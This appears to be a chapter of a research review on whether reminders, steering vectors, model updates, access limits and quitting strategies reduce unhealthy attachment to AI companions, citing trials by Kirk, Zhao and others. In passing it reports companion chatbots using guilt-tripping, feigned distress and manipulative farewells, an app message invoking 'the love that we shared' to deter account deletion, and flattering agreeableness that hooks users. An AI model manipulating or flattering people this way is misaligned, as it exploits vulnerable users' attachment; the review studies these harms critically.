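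California's reminder would be hard to evaluate even with good data from the companies, because it combines two messages, that the chatbot is a machine and that the user should take a break. If teenagers logged off sooner after seeing it, they might have followed the advice to rest without feeling any differently about the chatbot. Researchers would need to randomly assign regular users to see the machine notice, the suggestion to take a break, both or neither, and follow them for several months. They would have to measure users' control over their use, distress and time with other people, as well as how close they feel to the chatbot, since a reminder could help someone log off at night without making them less fond of it.

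Timing may matter as much as wording. Laestadius wants researchers to find out when companies should pause reminders as well as when they should send them. Under a fixed three-hour rule, a reminder could interrupt a teenager during a fantasy game or just after they have described being bullied. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect it to do more harm in the second case.

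## Do changes to the agent or limits on its use reduce unhealthy attachment?

Besides adding reminders, companies can change how a chatbot behaves or restrict access to it, and users can try to cut down their use themselves. Researchers have tested some of these approaches in randomised trials but have rarely measured whether people regained control over their use.

| What changes | Example | What researchers measured | Did dependence fall? |
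|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's manner | A model that makes less effort to befriend people | Reported attachment and well-being | Slightly, on an indirect measure |
| Its response to signs of reliance | ChatGPT encourages people to see their friends | The model's replies | Unknown |
| Its response to a goodbye | A neutral farewell | Time people stayed afterwards | Unknown |
| The effort of using it | A short wait before an app opens | How often people opened phone apps | Unknown for chatbots |
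| Access | Two weeks without AI assistants | Loneliness, social contact and problematic use | No significant change |
| What people do instead | A hobby, or time with friends | Whether people said it helped | Some said so, but there was no comparison group |

### Making the agent less relationship-seeking

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how hard a language model tried to form a relationship with its user. A relationship-seeking model jokes, claims to have emotions and experiences, talks about itself and shows that it values the user.

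A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a fixed list, v, that makes a model more relationship-seeking when they add it to its internal state, h. The new state is h + λv, where λ sets the strength of the change. The model was at its warmest at λ = 1, behaved as usual at 0, and was cold and formal at −1. This change is harder for users to override than a written instruction to be friendly.

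The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses. They also randomized whether participants discussed emotional topics or government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking models compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
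|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher out of 100 |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points higher |
| Relying on the AI | 2.7 points higher |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Finding the AI helpful | No significant difference |
| Emotional health after a month | No difference (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations) |
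| Social health after a month | No significant difference |

This trial is the best evidence that a company can weaken people's bonds with an agent by changing how it talks. But people who used the less friendly models were no healthier or better connected at the end of the month. The trial also didn't measure selectivity, so it can't show whether people would have minded switching to a different model with the same manner.

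Attachment was strongest at a warmth setting of λ = 0.5 and weaker at λ = 1, where people seem to have found the model overbearing. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 had a λ of about 0.28. Toning down an extremely effusive companion might therefore make people more attached to it, while making a typical assistant more formal would probably reduce attachment.

The researchers also looked for people who wanted the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that resembles addiction, and found it in 23% of participants. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, it was one more for every 11 people.

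"Wanting" here meant that a participant's sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month. Most of the overall rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. Some of them may have been sorry to lose a pleasant routine, so a person could fit the pattern without any loss of control.

Topic affected reliance more than manner did. People who discussed emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. But reliance was measured with questions about whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI and whether they acted on its advice, and someone who has spent the week debating government policy has less occasion for either. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial, which used a different measure, the assigned topic had no significant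 effect on emotional dependence.

Removing memory looks less promising. Participants easily noticed whether the model remembered them, but memory made little difference to most outcomes. Four weeks may be too short for shared history to matter much, so the result might not apply to someone who has confided in the same companion for years.

### Would a colder agent comfort people less?

Relationship-seeking models left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank over the month. People also found them more engaging than formal models, but that gap fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, because people tired of the friendly models and came to like the formal ones more. A company that asks people which model they prefer after a single conversation will therefore overestimate how much they would miss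 the warmth if it were removed.

Coldness seems to hurt most when users say goodbye, so curt farewells are evidently a poor replacement for manipulative ones. After the last session, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

People may not miss every friendly behaviour that is removed from a chatbot. *CompanionSim* (2026) reports two studies in which 628 and 3,646 people rated chatbots with and without companionship behaviours. In the first study, these behaviours made chatbots slightly less likeable and made people less inclined to trust their competence. These ratings are weak evidence of how people would feel if a companion they already had lost these behaviours.

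Some of the comfort may also come from an agent's advice rather than its manner. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), people who had used an exercise-coaching chatbot noticed more relief from the short stress exercises it suggested than from the way it delivered them. One participant found empathy helpful when moderately stressed but less so when extremely stressed. But feeling cared for seemed to motivate people, which matters because an exercise coach is useful only if people keep following its advice.

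De Freitas proposes keeping the comforting features, namely constant availability, validation and empathy, and removing those that exploit the user's concern for the companion, such as guilt-tripping and feigned distress. This would avoid most of the drawbacks of a colder agent. But it may leave one cause of overuse in place, because some people who called themselves addicted blamed the validation. One Reddit user studied by Shen and colleagues described getting hooked on a chatbot's endless compliments, and 12 other entries mentioned chatbots' agreeableness.

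The participants in the British trial started with the formal model and had no earlier companion to compare it with. People who already have a warm companion could experience a switch to a formal one as a loss, as Replika's users did after its sudden update. A company could reduce this risk by giving the more formal version to new users first.

### What OpenAI changed in ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people who seemed emotionally reliant on it. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers and rating replies. OpenAI trained the model to encourage contact with other people and to avoid replies that might support an exclusive attachment to it.

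OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that undesirable replies about emotional reliance fell by about 80% in real conversations after a model update. On 507 difficult conversations, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. An automated test scored the new model 97% compliant with OpenAI's standards, compared with 50% for the previous GPT-5.

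The three figures come from different conversations and use two older models for comparison, so they do not contradict one another. The clinicians' figure is probably the most informative because it does not depend on software to recognise a good reply, but clinicians assessing sensitive conversations agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the test conversations are deliberately hard, so the scores do not show how often ChatGPT gives a bad reply in ordinary use.

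All three figures measure what the model writes, not how dependent its users are. Suppose a man talks to ChatGPT for three hours every night and has stopped seeing his friends. Before the update, ten replies a night agree that he is better off without his friends. Afterwards, only two do. Undesirable replies have fallen by 80%, but if he still talks for three hours and still doesn't see them, he is as dependent as before. He may even talk for longer if he finds the new replies kinder.

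The average for all users could also be misleading. If the man disliked the new replies and moved to a companion app, ChatGPT would have one fewer conversation that could go wrong, so its score might improve even though he had only changed products.

OpenAI's own example of a good reply shows the difficulty of reducing attachment by changing what the agent says. The reply is kind and sensible, but it also gives a lonely person a reason to keep talking to ChatGPT. In the example, a user says that they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT answers that it is there to add to what people give, not to replace people, and that the user deserves connection with others. But it also writes "I can be here anytime you want to think out loud" and ends by asking what makes talking to it easier.

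OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. To test whether an update reduces this attachment, the company could release it to a random half of users first. It could then compare how much the two halves use ChatGPT at night and, with their consent, ask whether they see other people more often.

OpenAI has since added stricter rules for teenagers. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it trained the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with anyone the model knows or predicts to be under 18, or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. If a teenager seems to need support, the model should encourage them to talk to a parent, teacher or other trusted person. The model scored better than its predecessor on emotional reliance among under-18s, but this score also rates the model's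 replies.

### Neutral farewells, breaks and pauses

Replacing a manipulative farewell with a neutral one reduces the time people spend in a conversation after trying to end it, as the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues showed. This is one of the easier changes to justify because nobody loses any comfort. But it shortened conversations by less than a minute and a half per goodbye, a small part of a three-hour evening with an agent.

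Pressure to stay can also come from the app itself, not only from the companion. Shen and colleagues quote a message that Character.AI showed to users deleting their accounts, warning that they would lose "the love that we shared". One user found this manipulative and worried that it would change children's minds about leaving. Removing the message would mainly help people who had already decided to leave.

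Break prompts are meant for people who have not decided whether to stop. OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions, but its announcement gives no figures for their effect. The idea is older than chatbots. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists an earlier design that interrupts people after 20 minutes to ask whether they want to exit or continue, and another that gradually obscures the screen after prolonged unintended use.

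The closest evidence of an effect comes from other phone apps. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes a field experiment with 280 people in which a tool called One Sec made them wait briefly before an app opened and offered them the option of not opening it. They opened the apps 57% less often over six weeks. In another study, smartwatch prompts reduced screen time at first, but the effect shrank within two weeks.

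A delay of a few seconds before an app opens may reduce use because people often pick up their phones out of habit and do not much mind putting them down again. Someone who wants to tell a companion agent about a terrible day will probably wait. Such delays may therefore reduce compulsive use more than emotional dependence, even if both take up the same number of hours.

*Safety Nudges* (2026), a test of warnings inside chatbot conversations, cites research in which interruptions increased stress and people paid less and less attention to repeated security warnings. A company might therefore do better to interrupt rarely and let people set their own limits between conversations.

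### Limits on access

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters by late November, and would limit these conversations to two hours a day until then. If the company can tell how old its users are, the ban prevents teenagers from overusing its app. But teenagers who still want a companion could move to an app with weaker safeguards and end up worse off.

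Researchers could evaluate Character.AI's ban by following users who were just under and just over 18 when it began. The two groups should be alike in most ways, so if sleep, loneliness or time with friends changed only in the younger group, the ban would be a likely cause. Researchers would also have to ask which other chatbots participants used. Hours spent on Character.AI would not show whether the ban succeeded, because the ban reduces them by design.

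*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Of these, 306 were assigned to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices.

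| Outcome | Two weeks without AI, compared with one day |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Loneliness two weeks after they ended | 0.16 standard deviations lower |
| In-person interactions during the two weeks | 0.18 standard deviations more frequent |
| Emotional state | No significant difference |
| Time using AI afterwards, by people's own estimates | 0.43 standard deviations lower |
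| Time using ChatGPT afterwards, from usage records | No significant difference |
| Problematic use afterwards | No significant difference |

The fall in loneliness is small, but few other trials have found an effect on life outside the app. Some participants said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI, such as a recipe. This might also explain why the effect was larger among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, if they had stopped asking others for such help.

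The trial provides less evidence about dependence. People thought they used AI less afterwards, but the records of the 326 who shared them do not clearly confirm this. Problematic use fell in both the two-week and one-day groups. Without the one-day group for comparison, the researchers might have credited the two-week break with an improvement that also occurred without it.

These participants also differed from heavy users of companion apps. For 84% of them, productivity was the most frequent use, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. The researchers paid participants $80 to give up AI for two weeks and recruited only people willing to do so for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who would have found it hardest. The participants' emotional state did not worsen, which is reassuring for people who use ChatGPT to write emails, but someone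 who relies on a companion every night might find two weeks without it much more painful.

Zhao and colleagues suggest designing assistants that encourage contact with other people, which OpenAI has also tried to do. They do not recommend giving up AI as a lasting solution, because people would lose its benefits.

Dependence is difficult to measure even in a good trial. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who considered themselves dependent on AI tended to disagree with the statements researchers use to detect dependence. Their median answer to "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available" was 2.5 out of 5, compared with 1 for everyone else. If people who feel dependent score this low at the start, a trial could miss a real improvement because their scores have little room to fall. Time spent using AI did not match people's own sense of dependence well either.

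### What people who tried to quit found helpful

Shen and colleagues found 79 Reddit entries in which people said whether a strategy for cutting down had worked. The table lists the most common strategies.

| Strategy | Entries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing or stopping use, often by deleting the app | 28 | Helpful in 13, unhelpful in 15 |
| Similar activities without AI, or hobbies | 20 | Helpful in 18 of the 19 entries about escapist roleplay |
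| Making real connections | 7 | Helpful in all 4 entries by companion users and none of the 3 by roleplayers |

Deleting an app is easy to undo. One person repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats but still could not stop using it. Of the 197 entries that described symptoms of addiction, 45 mentioned failed attempts to cut down. Such attempts were about equally common among roleplayers and companion users.

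People did better when they found something else that met the same need. Roleplayers wrote their own stories, drew, played games or joined roleplaying groups with other people. One suggested hobbies that suit the characters, such as trying new recipes if the stories featured chefs. A companion user deleted the app, got back in touch with old friends and made new ones.

A hobby might not be enough for someone attached to one particular chatbot, because it could take up their time without replacing the companion. Friends might come closer to replacing it.

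The numbers are too small to establish that different users need different substitutes. If real connections worked equally well for both groups, a split of four out of four and none out of three would occur by chance about once in 35 times, but the researchers made many such comparisons. People who failed may also have stopped posting, and those who succeeded may have been less dependent from the start. Someone who feels well enough to call an old friend may already be recovering.

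In a fairly simple randomised trial, researchers could recruit people who want to cut down on using a companion app and record whether they mainly roleplay with the companion or mainly talk to it. They would randomly assign each person to delete the app, delete it and take up a similar activity, or delete it and spend the time with other people. The trial should last several months, since someone who has been away from an app for a week may easily download it again.

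### Planned endings for robots and apps

Researchers who lend a robot to a family eventually have to take it back, and a company may know months in advance that it will close an app. The researchers or the company could reduce use gradually, script a farewell, or let people keep the robot or their companion's data.

In Oberlender and Erel's experiment with an industrial robot arm, fewer students used words such as "dying" after the gentler of two endings. But the students had known the arm for only two minutes and had little to lose. The owners who heard Jibo's farewell speech had lived with the robot for much longer, but they all faced the same shutdown, so we can't tell from their reactions whether the speech made the loss easier or harder.

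Letting users keep the robot avoids the problem, at least if the robot works without its maker's servers. The Toronto families who kept their Luka robots could let the relationship fade at their own pace. Users of an app that has shut down can't do this unless the company lets them move their companion elsewhere.

The goodbyes in the trial by Kirk and colleagues are the closest equivalent for language agents. People who chose to say goodbye reported more sadness about the conversations ending than those who did not (65.6 versus 35.9 out of 100). People who are sad to leave have more reason to say goodbye, so this difference doesn't show that the goodbye upset them. Researchers would have to offer a goodbye to a random half of participants to find out whether it helps.

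Researchers could test the other endings at the close of any long robot study. Some families would return the robot on a date they had known from the start, some would use it less each week before returning it, some would hold a farewell, and some would keep it. The researchers should visit again a month later, because a child who seems untroubled when the robot leaves may later start asking for it at bedtime.
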